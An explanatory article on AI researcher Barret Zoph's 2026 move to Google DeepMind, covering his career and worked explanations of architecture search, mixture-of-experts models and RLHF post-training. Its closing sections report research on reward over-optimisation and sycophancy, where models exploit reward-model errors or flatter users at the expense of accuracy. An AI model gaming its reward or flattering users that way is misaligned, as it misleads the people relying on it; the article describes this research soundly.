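# Barret Zoph's move to Google DeepMind as Vice President of Research

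## The appointment and the terms needed to follow it

Barret Zoph is an artificial intelligence (AI) researcher who has held senior jobs at several companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. On 26 August 2026 he announced that he was joining Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, where he became Vice President of Research. He works there on the later stages of training for Gemini, Google's family of general-purpose AI models. He had started at Google, working from 2016 to 2022 at Google Brain, an older research group that merged with DeepMind in 2023.

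### What Zoph and Google said

Zoph announced the move in a short post on X. According to a summary by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, *被开除的Thinking Machines CTO，又离开OpenAI回谷歌了* (2026), he wrote that he would focus on reinforcement learning (training a model by scoring its attempts) and post-training (the stages that turn a raw language model into a usable assistant), and that more news would follow. He also recalled starting his AI career in Google Brain's residency programme and said that Google had everything it needed for lasting success in the field.

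The Reuters article *Thinking Machines Lab co-founder Barret Zoph joins Google*, by Bueno Rebolledo and Bhat, reported the same day that Zoph would be Vice President of Research.

In a one-sentence statement quoted by IT之家 in *OpenAI前研究员巴雷特·佐夫重返谷歌，助力Gemini研发* (2026), Google spokesperson Thomas Schoenfelder said the company looked forward to Zoph's return and to his bringing his expertise in reinforcement learning and post-training to the Gemini team. The link to Gemini rests on this statement, which doesn't specify Zoph's role on the team. Neither Schoenfelder nor Zoph said that Zoph would lead Gemini's post-training.

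Google published *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026), a letter about changes at DeepMind, when Demis Hassabis stepped aside as its chief executive. Zoph's appointment came three weeks after the letter.

### The employers, 2016 to 2026

DeepMind, founded in 2010, and Google Brain were separate groups throughout Zoph's first period at Google. In 2023 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, combined them into one unit, as Hassabis told his staff in *Announcing Google DeepMind*. Zoph had already left by then, so the organisation he has now joined did not exist when he last worked at Google.

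OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Thinking Machines Lab is a younger AI company that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, launched with Zoph and others in February 2025. It is small compared with the other two. TechCrunch's *Meta’s loss is Thinking Machines’ gain* put its staff at around 140 in 2026.

| Period | Employer | Zoph's title |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 to September 2022 | Google Brain | Resident at first, later Staff Research Scientist |
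| September 2022 to autumn 2024 | OpenAI | Vice President of Research (Post-Training) |
| October 2024 to 14 January 2026 | Thinking Machines Lab | Co-founder and Chief Technology Officer |
| January to June 2026 | OpenAI | Vice President and General Manager, Enterprise |
| Announced 26 August 2026 | Google DeepMind | Vice President of Research |

Sources disagree on some of these dates. IT之家 dates Zoph's arrival at OpenAI to August 2022, while 机器之心 and CEO Insights India's *OpenAI Brings Back Barret Zoph to Lead Enterprise Push* date it to September. He announced his first departure from OpenAI on 25 September 2024, the same day as Murati and the chief research officer Bob McGrew, and Fortune (2024) covered all three exits the next day. CEO Insights India lists that job as ending in October, presumably because he announced his exit before his last day.

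Zoph's start date at Thinking Machines is similarly ambiguous. CEO Insights India and TechCrunch's *OpenAI is coming for those sweet enterprise dollars in 2026* both date his role there from October 2024, four months before the company's public launch.

Zoph's earlier titles are better documented. His personal website, *Barret Zoph*, listed him as a former Staff Research Scientist at Google Brain and as OpenAI's Vice President of Research (Post-Training), and Stanford HAI's short biography, also titled *Barret Zoph*, gives the same titles. Sources disagree on whether he held the OpenAI title from the start. CEO Insights India describes him as a vice president for the whole period from 2022 (under the garbled title "vice president of post-training inference"), whereas 机器之心 describes him as working his way up to the role.

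Zoph and Murati give conflicting accounts of his departure from Thinking Machines in January 2026. His second stay at OpenAI ended after five months. The Verge reported his exit on 19 June in *Barret Zoph is out at OpenAI again after just five months*, and OpenAI confirmed it. A few days later, *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (Axios, 2026) listed it among a series of moves by prominent researchers. The DeepMind post came about ten weeks after the Verge report. His completed jobs had lasted, in order, six years, two years, roughly fifteen months and five months.

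### Pre-training, post-training and reinforcement learning

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers a little at a time to improve the function's output by some measure. Developers train a model in stages, which differ mainly in the measure used.

Pre-training is the first and largest stage. The model receives stretches of text from an enormous collection and predicts what comes next. When it gives the true continuation a low probability, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make that continuation more likely. After enough repetitions, the model has learned a great deal of grammar, fact and reasoning, since all of these help with prediction. But it still only continues text, so if a user types a question, it might produce an answer, or it might produce more questions, as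 in an exam paper.

Post-training is everything done afterwards to make the model useful. The simplest form is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect examples of good answers and train the model to imitate them. In Sequoia Capital's *Google’s Jeff Dean on the Coming Era of Virtual Engineers*, Dean, then Google's chief scientist, described reinforcement learning and post-training together as making models better and "guiding them into the ways that we want them to behave".

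That heading covers a wide range of work. Zoph's website listed alignment, tool use, evaluations, ChatGPT, search and multimodality among the subjects his OpenAI team worked on. Alignment here means getting a model to act as its developers and users intend. Tool use means letting a model run code or call a search engine. Evaluations test what a model can do and how it behaves. A multimodal model handles images or sound as well as text.

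Reinforcement learning replaces the example answer with a score. Suppose the task is to write a small program. The model makes many attempts, a computer runs each one against a set of tests, and each attempt that passes gets a point. The training procedure then adjusts the model to make what it did in the successful attempts more likely, and the cycle repeats with the changed model. Developers don't have to write out the right answer in advance, but they do need a score that tracks what they want, which is easy to supply for a program with good tests and much harder for tactful advice.

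Reinforcement learning is a training method and post-training is a stage of training, though people in the field often use the terms almost interchangeably, and Zoph paired them in his post. Post-training also includes supervised fine-tuning, which doesn't use reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is also used well outside post-training. *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, an early paper Zoph wrote with Quoc Le, used it to design neural networks automatically, according to his website. There the "attempt" was a proposed network and the score was how well that network performed. Since the job is on Gemini in 2026, Zoph's post probably refers to reinforcement learning applied to language models during post-training.

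### What a vice president of research does

AI companies have no shared definition of "Vice President of Research". The title usually goes to someone who manages the people working in an area of research. That person decides which ideas get scarce computing time, hires staff, settles disputes between teams, and is responsible for what ends up in the next model. IT之家 describes Zoph's first job at OpenAI similarly, as managing the post-training team day to day and turning base models into products.

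A vice president at Google can have a good deal of authority over Gemini. Osawa and Victor's *Veteran Google Researcher Joins ByteDance as AI Rivalry Intensifies* described Wu Yonghui, who left for the Chinese company ByteDance, as a Google vice president and one of the key researchers in charge of the Gemini models. Zoph may not have the same authority, because a company of Google's size can give the same rank to people with much narrower jobs.

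The other half of Zoph's last OpenAI title was general manager, someone responsible for a product line as a business. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI’s former head of sales is entering VC*, summarised a report on an internal OpenAI memo that put Zoph in charge of the effort to sell AI to businesses. The memo also introduced general managers for products including ChatGPT, enterprise, the coding tool Codex and advertising, to tie research, product and engineering more closely together. His move to DeepMind therefore also returned him to research management.

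Zoph's manager, the number of people who report to him and his pay are not public. The reporting line would be the most informative of these, because Google was reportedly reorganising DeepMind. Bueno Rebolledo and Bhat noted that, according to two sources, Google had told staff on 6 August that some teams were leaving DeepMind for the wider company, so even an organisation chart from July would be unreliable. On pay, The Next Web wrote in *Barret Zoph is going back to Google* that packages at this level reportedly run to tens of millions of dollars and that companies almost never disclose them, but nobody has confirmed a figure for Zoph.

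### Errors in the coverage

Several reports of the appointment contain mistakes, and some of them change what the move appears to mean.

Zoph said in his announcement that he would work on post-training, and Google's spokesperson named the Gemini team. The Next Web nevertheless reported that the job had "no published remit", that nobody had said which team he would join, and that he and Google had otherwise kept quiet. It described his work as mostly neural architecture search and large-scale model training, omitting the two years in which he ran post-training at OpenAI. It inferred that Google wanted a foundational researcher to hold the research side together while the rest of the laboratory turned towards products. That inference looks weak because post-training is about as close to the product as research gets, and his OpenAI team's work included both ChatGPT and search.

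Thinking Machines' valuation has caused more confusion. In July 2025 the company raised about $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion. In November Bloomberg reported that it was in talks to raise more at around $50 billion. According to 机器之心, those talks had ended without a deal by January 2026, the month Zoph left. Later in 2026, TechCrunch still gave the valuation as $12 billion. Yet The Next Web wrote of valuations that "climbed from $12bn towards a reported $50bn", and found it odd that a company raising money at such prices would lose its founders. No investor is known to have paid the $50 billion price, and the departures are much less puzzling if the company's last agreed valuation was $12 billion.

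Before joining DeepMind, Zoph spent five months on the business side of OpenAI. His own profile lists his 2026 title as Vice President and General Manager, Enterprise, and 机器之心 gives the same title. ChatAI's *OpenAI Launches Frontier, a New Platform to Deploy AI Agents Inside Enterprises* also refers to him as a general manager. Bueno Rebolledo and Bhat wrote that he came to DeepMind after serving as Vice President of Research at OpenAI, but he held that title in his first period there, up to 2024. Their error makes the DeepMind job look like a move between identical research posts. Drecksler (2026), in *Google hires Thinking Machines co-founder Barret Zoph as a VP of research*, mentioned the business role but described it as selling Codex to companies. That is probably too narrow, since the memo that Goldman summarised treated Codex and enterprise as separate lines.

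The remaining errors concern dates. The Next Web's headline had Zoph returning to Google "six years and two startups later", but he had been away for four years; six is how long he stayed at Google Brain. It also credited him with roughly eighteen months at Thinking Machines, but he was there for fifteen months counting from October 2024, or eleven counting from the public launch. The figure may have come from the gap between that launch and the DeepMind post, which is eighteen months. IT之家 wrote that he announced his departure from Google in September 2024, but the company he left that month was OpenAI, which the same article says he joined in 2022.

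## Zoph's research at Google Brain, 2016 to 2022

Zoph joined Google Brain straight after a computer science degree at the University of Southern California. According to 机器之心, he had worked on machine translation at the university, and his first widely cited paper was about translating languages with little training text.

Zoph became known at Google for two lines of work. Until about 2018 he worked on neural architecture search, in which an algorithm instead of a person chooses the structure of a neural network. By 2021 he had turned to mixture of experts, a way of building very large language models that use only a small part of their parameters for each piece of text. His main co-authors were Quoc Le on architecture search and William Fedus and Noam Shazeer on mixture of experts. Le and Shazeer left Google in the months before Zoph returned.

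### A network that designs networks

Before training a neural network, someone has to decide how many layers it has, what each layer does and which layers feed into which. In 2016, experts mostly made these choices through experience and trial and error. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) used a second network, the controller, to make them instead.

They started from the idea that a network's design can be written as a list of settings. For image recognition they used convolutional networks, in which each layer slides a set of small filters across the picture. For each layer, the controller had to choose the filter height (1, 3, 5 or 7), the filter width (the same four options), the number of filters (24, 36, 48 or 64) and which earlier layers fed into it. Without counting the connections, that gives 64 options per layer and about 10^27 possible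 15-layer networks, which is too many to try.

The search ran in a loop:

1. The controller writes out a design one setting at a time, drawing each setting at random from probabilities that depend on the settings before it.
2. A computer builds that network and trains it from scratch, with 50 passes over 45,000 images.
3. The trained network classifies 5,000 images held back from training. Its accuracy on them (the validation accuracy) supplies the reward.
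4. The training procedure adjusts the controller to make designs with above-average rewards more likely.

Ordinary training doesn't work for the last step. It needs to know how a tiny change in each number would change the result, and there is no such thing as a tiny change from a filter width of 3 to one of 5. Zoph and Le therefore used a policy gradient, a reinforcement learning method that needs only the final score. Their version was the REINFORCE rule, which dates from 1992. For a batch of $m$ designs with $T$ settings each, it moves the controller's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

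$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}(R_k-b)\,\nabla_{\theta}\bigl(\log p_{k,1}+\log p_{k,2}+\dots+\log p_{k,T}\bigr)$$

Here $p_{k,t}$ is the probability the controller gave to the setting it chose at step $t$ of the $k$-th design, $R_k$ is that design's reward, and the gradient term is the direction that makes the chosen settings more likely. The baseline $b$ is a running average of earlier rewards, so the update makes a design more likely if its reward is above that average and less likely if it is below.

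Suppose the controller makes only one choice, a filter width of 3 or 5. It has one adjustable score per option and starts at even odds. The reward is accuracy, which is 0.90 for width 3 and 0.94 for width 5, and the baseline is 0.92. At even odds, the gradient is +0.5 for the score of the option drawn and −0.5 for the other. If the controller draws width 3, the reward minus the baseline is −0.02, so before the step size is applied, the change is −0.01 for the width 3 score and +0.01 for the width 5 score. If it draws width 5, the difference is +0.02 and the scores change by the same amounts, so either draw shifts the controller towards width 5. With a step size of 10, one update raises the probability of width 5 from 50% to about 55%.

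Now remove the baseline. An accuracy of 0.90 is a positive reward, so drawing width 3 would move its score by +0.45 and the other by −0.45, and the same step size would leave the controller almost certain of the worse option. Such errors cancel out over enough draws, but each draw here meant training a whole network, which could take hours. (The actual reward was the cube of the best accuracy from the last five passes, presumably to spread out the better designs.)

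Zoph and Le ran 800 networks at a time on 800 graphics processors (GPUs), and the controller tried 12,800 designs. They tested the results on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories. The simplest version of the search produced a 15-layer network with an error rate of 5.50%. Having the controller also choose the strides (how far each filter moves at a time) gave it more options to search, and its best network had an error rate of 6.01%. Zoph and Le then grouped the layers into blocks of three and added two image-shrinking layers at positions they chose themselves, which lowered the error rate to 4.47%. Adding 40 filters to every layer by hand lowered it to 3.65%, the paper's headline figure.

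A comparable version of DenseNet, a leading human design, had an error of 3.74%, and another version, with a feature the search did not use, had 3.46%. So the method roughly matched the best human designs on images, though two human designers gave it a fair amount of help.

The language result was a clearer success. The controller designed a recurrent cell, the unit that text models of that period applied repeatedly as they processed text. Zoph and Le measured the resulting model's perplexity on Penn Treebank, a small body of English text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between. After the controller had tried 15,000 of about 6 × 10^16 possible designs, their best model reached 62.4, against the previous record of 66.0. The cell also slightly improved Google's translation system when they added it without further tuning.

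### NASNet and the repeated block

According to a later paper by Zoph, the CIFAR-10 search took 28 days on the 800 processors, or 22,400 GPU-days. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of the field, says two weeks, which would halve the figure. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 by 32 pixels. Running the same search on ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million larger photographs in 1,000 categories, would have taken far too much computation to be feasible.

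In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017), Zoph, Vasudevan, Jonathon Shlens and Le got round this by greatly narrowing the search. They had noticed that good human designs tend to repeat one motif many times, so they fixed the overall layout themselves and had the controller design only the repeated block, which they called a cell. One type of cell kept the image the same size, and the other halved its height and width.

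Each cell had five parts, and each part required five decisions: two inputs, an operation to apply to each of them, and a way of combining the results. The whole design therefore required 50 decisions. The operations came from a list of 13 that were already common in published networks.

A cell's design doesn't fix the network's depth or the image size, so the team could search on CIFAR-10 with short stacks of cells, then build a taller stack from the best cell and train it on ImageNet. They also trained each candidate for 20 passes instead of 50 and fully trained only the best 250 of 20,000. The search took four days on about 500 processors, or 2,000 GPU-days. That was an elevenfold drop, but the newer processors were faster, and Zoph and colleagues estimated that the gain in efficiency apart from hardware was about sevenfold.

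They called the resulting network NASNet. Its average error on CIFAR-10 was 2.40%. On ImageNet it classified 82.7% of pictures correctly, 1.2 percentage points more than the best published human design. An unpublished human design had also reached 82.7% but needed nearly twice as many operations per picture. A small version for phones scored 74.0%, about three points above the closest human design. I would put more weight on the ImageNet result than the CIFAR-10 one, since the search used no ImageNet pictures and so could not have fitted the cell to that test.

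### Cheaper searches and the random-search objection

Even 2,000 GPU-days was beyond most university groups. Zoph helped write one of the main answers, *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan, Zoph, Le and Jeff Dean, 2018). The paper pointed out that earlier searches trained thousands of networks to completion, recorded one number for each and discarded the trained parameters. Its method, ENAS, treats every candidate as a path through one large network. Candidates that share a component also share its parameters, so no candidate has to be trained from scratch. A search took under 16 hours on a single GPU, less than a thousandth of the GPU time that earlier searches needed.

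*DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018) dropped the controller and reinforcement learning. It ran all the candidate operations at each point in the cell, rather than choosing one, and took a weighted average of their outputs. Because the weights could vary continuously, ordinary gradient descent could adjust them alongside the network's own parameters. At the end, it kept the operations with the largest weights.

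| Search | How it chose designs | Search cost in GPU-days | CIFAR-10 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le | Reinforcement learning, whole network | 22,400 | 3.65% |
| Zoph and colleagues (NASNet, small version) | Reinforcement learning, repeated cell | 2,000 | 2.65% |
| Pham and colleagues (ENAS) | Reinforcement learning, shared parameters | Under 1 | 2.89% |
| Liu and colleagues (DARTS) | Gradient descent | A few | 2.76% |

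The more awkward question was whether the search algorithm did much better than random choice. Zoph had tested this in both of his early papers by picking designs at random from the same set of options, training them and keeping the best. In the NASNet experiments, the best design from reinforcement learning beat the best random one by over one percentage point, but the gap was smaller than in 2016, and the paper called random search "a difficult baseline to beat". If random designs do nearly as well, much of the method's success comes from the options people chose to include.

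In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) sampled designs at random, started training them and stopped the weak ones early, using about as much computing as DARTS. This reached an error of 2.85% on CIFAR-10, slightly better than ENAS, and a perplexity of 56.4 on Penn Treebank, against 56.3 for ENAS. DARTS still did better. Li and Talwalkar also examined 12 recent papers on architecture search from the main machine learning conferences and found that outsiders could not exactly reproduce any of them. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) criticized many papers in the field for omitting a comparison with random search.

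According to *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019), parameter sharing may cause the search to rank designs wrongly, because parameters that have to serve every candidate can't be the best ones for any single candidate.

Random search doesn't always do so well, though. *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) tested it on NASBench-101, a benchmark for which researchers had already trained every candidate, so the best possible result was known. Even after 2,000 random designs, the average result was 93.66% accuracy, while the best available design had 94.18%, a large gap at that level. Random search seems harder to beat when people have already filtered the options well, as in NASNet.

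The 2023 survey credits the 2016 paper with the modern revival of architecture search, but treats reinforcement learning as a method of the early years. *Automated Deep Learning* (2021) reported criticism that NASNet-style cells contain too many parallel paths, which slows the finished network. Researchers were still working on architecture search in 2026, and *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) still describes random search as a strong baseline. Zoph moved on from architecture search, and his later Google papers modify the transformer, a human-designed architecture, by hand.

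Zoph's experience with reinforcement learning carried over to later work better than the designs did. For NASNet, he had replaced REINFORCE with proximal policy optimization, a more stable algorithm that OpenAI later applied to language models.

### Switch Transformers: one expert per token

A conventional, or dense, language model uses every parameter to process every token (a word or piece of a word), so doubling the parameters roughly doubles the computing needed per token. A mixture-of-experts model can add parameters without a proportional increase in computing. Some of its layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that selects which of them process each token. The memory the model needs depends on its total parameters, while the computing per token depends mostly on its active parameters, the ones used for that token.

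Shazeer and others had built such layers for language in 2017. They sent each token to at least two experts because they thought the router could not learn without comparing experts. In *Switch Transformers* (2021), Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer sent each token to only one expert and found that this worked. The paper lists Fedus and Zoph as equal contributors.

Take a layer with four experts, and a token for which the router computes scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 and −1.0. The router turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to each score and dividing by the total:

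$$p_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+e^{s_3}+e^{s_4}}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of expert $i$, and the probabilities are 0.64, 0.23, 0.10 and 0.03. Only expert 1 processes the token, and the layer multiplies its output by 0.64. This multiplication makes the final error depend on the probability, so training can adjust the router to raise the probability when expert 1 helped and lower it when it didn't. Under the older scheme, expert 2 would also have processed the token, and the layer would have added 0.23 times its output.

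A problem arises when the router sends many tokens to the same expert. The experts sit on different chips, and the hardware requires each expert's capacity to be set in advance. Fedus and colleagues set it at the number of tokens divided by the number of experts, times an adjustable safety factor. Suppose the router sends four of a batch's eight tokens to expert 1, two to expert 2, and one each to experts 3 and 4. With a safety factor of 1, each expert has room for two tokens. Two of expert 1's tokens overflow and go on to the next layer unprocessed, while experts 3 and 4 each have an empty place. A factor of 1.5 gives each expert room for three tokens, so only one overflows, but more places stay empty.

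To even out the traffic, they added a penalty to the training objective, the load-balancing loss:

$$\text{loss}=\alpha\,N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\,P_i$$

$N$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is the share of tokens sent to expert $i$, $P_i$ is the average probability the router gave that expert, and $\alpha$ is 0.01. In the example the shares are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. If the average probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.15, the sum is 0.3125 and the penalty is 0.0125. Perfectly even traffic would give 0.01, and sending everything to one expert with full confidence would give 0.04. Training can't adjust the shares directly, because they come from all-or-nothing choices, but it can adjust the probabilities. Lowering the busiest expert's probability reduces the penalty most.

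The comparisons were with T5, Google's dense language model of the time. A Switch model with 64 experts and the same computing per token reached the quality of the small T5-Base in one-seventh of the time on the same hardware. People usually quote this sevenfold speed-up, which is the most favorable of these comparisons. The speed-up was 2.5 times against T5-Large, which uses 3.5 times as much computing per token. The largest Switch model, with 1.6 trillion parameters, reached a given quality four times as fast as the largest T5.

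The 1.6 trillion figure is easy to misread. That model had 2,048 experts in each of 30 layers, and the published dimensions give each expert about 25.6 million parameters. Multiplying these gives 1.57 trillion, so nearly the whole model consists of experts. One expert in each of the 30 layers comes to only about 0.77 billion, and the shared parts of the network add roughly another billion. The active count is therefore a little under two billion, around a thousandth of the total. (机器之心 gives it as under three billion, which is consistent.)

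A Switch model with 395 billion parameters predicted text better than the largest T5 model, but after fine-tuning it scored lower on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests (87.5 against 89.3). The Switch model had been trained on only about half as much text, which may explain some of the gap. Its training was also sometimes unstable, with sudden jumps in error, and the team did not complete the full run.

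### ST-MoE and the router z-loss

*ST-MoE* (2022) addressed both problems. Zoph, Irwan Bello and Fedus contributed equally to the paper, and their co-authors were Sameer Kumar, Nan Du, Yanping Huang, Dean and Shazeer.

They traced much of the instability to rounding. To save time and memory, large models store most numbers in a format with few digits, and the rounding errors grow with the size of the number. The router then puts its scores through an exponential, which magnifies small differences. In the paper's example, ten options score 128 and one scores 128.5. The higher-scoring option should get a probability of 0.142, but the format rounds 128.5 to 128, which makes all eleven scores equal and lowers that probability to 0.091.

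Their remedy was another penalty, the router z-loss, which discourages large scores:

$$L_z=\text{average over tokens of }\bigl[\ln(e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+\dots+e^{s_N})\bigr]^2$$

As before, $s_1$ to $s_N$ are the router's scores for one token, one for each of the $N$ experts. For the four scores used earlier (2.0, 1.0, 0.1 and −1.0), the logarithm is 2.45 and its square is 6.0. Adding 100 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged but raises the square to about 10,500. The router can therefore avoid the penalty by producing small scores, without changing the probabilities. The team gave this loss a weight of 0.001 in the overall objective.

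In their tests, four of six ordinary training runs were stable, as were all three runs with the z-loss. This is limited evidence, because if two in three runs are stable anyway, three in a row will be stable by luck about 30% of the time. The comparison with other remedies is more persuasive. Several of them also gave three stable runs out of three, but they made the model worse, in one case disastrously, while the z-loss made it slightly better. The team then used the z-loss to train a model with 269 billion parameters that required as much computation as a dense model with 32 billion. After fine-tuning, it scored 91.2 on SuperGLUE, a new record.

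Zoph and colleagues also reversed the best-known choice in the Switch paper, which was to send each token to only one expert. They recommended two experts after finding a small gain at a larger scale of training, about a twentieth of the gain from tripling the size of a dense model.

Mixture of experts has lasted much better than the architecture search of 2016. *MoE-RBench* (2024) describes picking the few highest-scoring experts as the dominant routing method, usually with an extra loss such as load balancing. *OLMoE* (2024), a report on an openly released model from outside Google, retested the z-loss at the same weight of 0.001. The z-loss reduced training spikes and improved results, so the developers kept it even though it reduced speed by about 2%. Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) describes the models as sparse mixture-of-experts transformers, so Zoph has come back to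 a family of models built on an approach he helped make practical.

*ST-MoE* also showed that sparse models nearly memorized small fine-tuning datasets and then did worse than dense models on new examples. The dense model did better on a task with 250 training examples, but the sparse model was several points ahead on one with over 100,000. Sparse models needed smaller batches and higher learning rates than dense models, and reusing a dense model's settings could erase the advantage gained in pre-training. The paper left adapting language models through reinforcement learning to future work, which Zoph took up after moving to OpenAI later that year.

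## Post-training at OpenAI, 2022 to 2024

OpenAI already had a working method for post-training when Zoph arrived in September 2022. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) had described it six months earlier and called the resulting models InstructGPT. Zoph, then at Google, took no part in that work. According to OpenAI (2022), ChatGPT used the same methods with slight differences in data collection. OpenAI has published much less about training its later models, so the InstructGPT paper remains the best public account of the work Zoph joined.

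### Examples and comparisons

Ouyang and colleagues started from GPT-3, a pre-trained model that often failed to follow instructions. They used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors, whom they hired to write good answers to prompts. The contractors wrote most of the prompts themselves, and the rest came from people trying out earlier versions on OpenAI's website. This produced about 13,000 examples. Supervised fine-tuning on these examples works like pre-training, except that the model learns to predict the contractor's answer.

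The team trained the model on the examples 16 times. After the first pass, the model got worse at predicting answers it hadn't seen, but people's ratings of the answers it wrote kept improving, so the team continued.

When OpenAI released ChatGPT, it pointed out a drawback of imitation. Contractors write the example answers from their own knowledge, but the ideal answer depends on what information the model has. If a contractor correctly names the author of an obscure book that the model has no information about, training teaches the model to supply a name anyway.

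For the next step, the contractors only had to rank the model's answers, between four and nine for each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine gives 36.

The team used these pairs to train a reward model, whose score stands in for human judgement. It began as a copy of the fine-tuned language model, but with a single number $r$ as its output instead of a next word. For each pair, training reduces this loss:

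$$\text{loss}=-\log\sigma(r_{\text{preferred}}-r_{\text{rejected}}),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the scores into a probability that a contractor would prefer the first answer. Suppose the preferred answer scores 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference is 1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. Training pushes the two scores apart with a strength equal to one minus the probability, which is 0.73 for the wrong ranking, 0.27 for the right one and 0.05 once the preferred answer leads by 3 points.

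The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would leave it unchanged. The team therefore shifted the scale so that the contractors' own example answers averaged zero.

The reward model correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors whose judgements it was trained on, and 69.6% of those made by other contractors. The contractors agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, so the reward model's accuracy was close to the best possible.

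### Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drift

The third step uses the same loop as Zoph's architecture search, except that the model writes answers to about 31,000 prompts instead of designing networks, and the reward is the reward model's score instead of accuracy. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimization, which limits how much a single update can change the model.

They didn't train on the score alone. They subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the model that supervised fine-tuning had produced:

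$$\text{objective}=r(x,y)-\beta\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, $\pi_{\text{RL}}$ is the probability the model in training assigns to that answer, and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the probability the starting model assigns to it. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

In an example with $\beta=0.1$, the reward model gives a plain answer 2.0, and the model in training is 20 times as likely to write it as the starting model was. The logarithm of 20 is 3.0, so the penalty is 0.3 and the total is 1.7. A second answer, full of phrases that happen to raise its score, gets 2.4 but has become 8,100 times as likely. The logarithm of 8,100 is 9.0, so the penalty is 0.9 and the total is 1.5. Training therefore favours the plain answer. With $\beta=0.02$, the totals would be 1.94 and 2.22, and training would favour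 the second answer.

Ratios this large are less extreme than they look, because a 100-token answer becomes about 20 times as likely if each token becomes 3% more likely. If an answer becomes less likely than before, its penalty becomes a bonus, but the average over the model's own answers is never negative. That average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another.

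Reinforcement learning also made the model worse at some ordinary language tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. To limit this, the team mixed some pre-training, in which the model learns to predict general text, into each round of reinforcement learning. Most of the lost performance came back, and contractors liked the answers about as much as before.

### What InstructGPT achieved

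Contractors compared the models' answers to prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, to the GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time. When the team gave GPT-3 a carefully written introduction with examples, the contractors still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-size GPT-3.

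Those comparisons mix the effects of all three steps. Comparisons with a model of the same size that had only been through supervised fine-tuning better show what the reward model and reinforcement learning added, and InstructGPT won 73.4% of them. On tasks that required sticking to information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. When asked to be respectful, it produced toxic text about 25% less often than GPT-3, but it did no better on tests of social bias.

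The model may have learned only the preferences of the 40 contractors who supplied its training data. Contractors who had supplied none preferred its outputs by similar margins, which is some evidence against this, but they came from the same agencies. Over 96% of the prompts were also in English.

### ChatGPT and the faults of a learned reward

For ChatGPT, OpenAI's trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant and using suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these conversations with the InstructGPT data. Trainers then ranked alternative replies from their own chats with the system, and the company repeated the reward-model and reinforcement-learning steps several times. The base model came from the GPT-3.5 series, which finished pre-training in early 2022, before Zoph joined.

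OpenAI acknowledged at launch that ChatGPT was too wordy and overused stock phrases. It attributed this to trainers' preference for longer answers and to over-optimisation, in which continued training against a reward model raises a language model's score while the quality of its answers falls. This happens because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and with more training the language model increasingly adapts to the reward model's errors.

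OpenAI's announcement cited *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, which measured the effect. Asking people to judge every answer would have been too expensive, so the three researchers let a large reward model play the part of the humans. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, then trained language models against the smaller ones. The small model's score went on rising, but the large model's score rose, peaked and fell. With reinforcement learning, the large model's score followed this curve:

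$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta_{0}\log d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and $\alpha$ and $\beta_0$ are constants that depend on the reward model. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta_0=0.4$, chosen only for illustration, quality peaks at a divergence of about 20 and returns to its starting level at about 148. Larger reward models did better before the peak. Gao and his co-authors also found that the drift penalty didn't improve quality for a given amount of drift, and had much the same effect as stopping training early. This was somewhat disappointing, because Ouyang and colleagues had added the penalty to limit over-optimisation.

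Sycophancy, in which a model agrees with or flatters the user at the expense of accuracy, has a related cause. People tend to rate agreement highly, and a reward model learns this preference from their comparisons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested the reward model behind Claude 2, a chatbot from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. They gave it common misconceptions, each with a persuasive answer that endorsed the mistake and a brief truthful correction. It scored the sycophantic answer higher 95% of the time. This happened much less often when the truthful answer explained the mistake, but still almost half the time on the hardest misconceptions.

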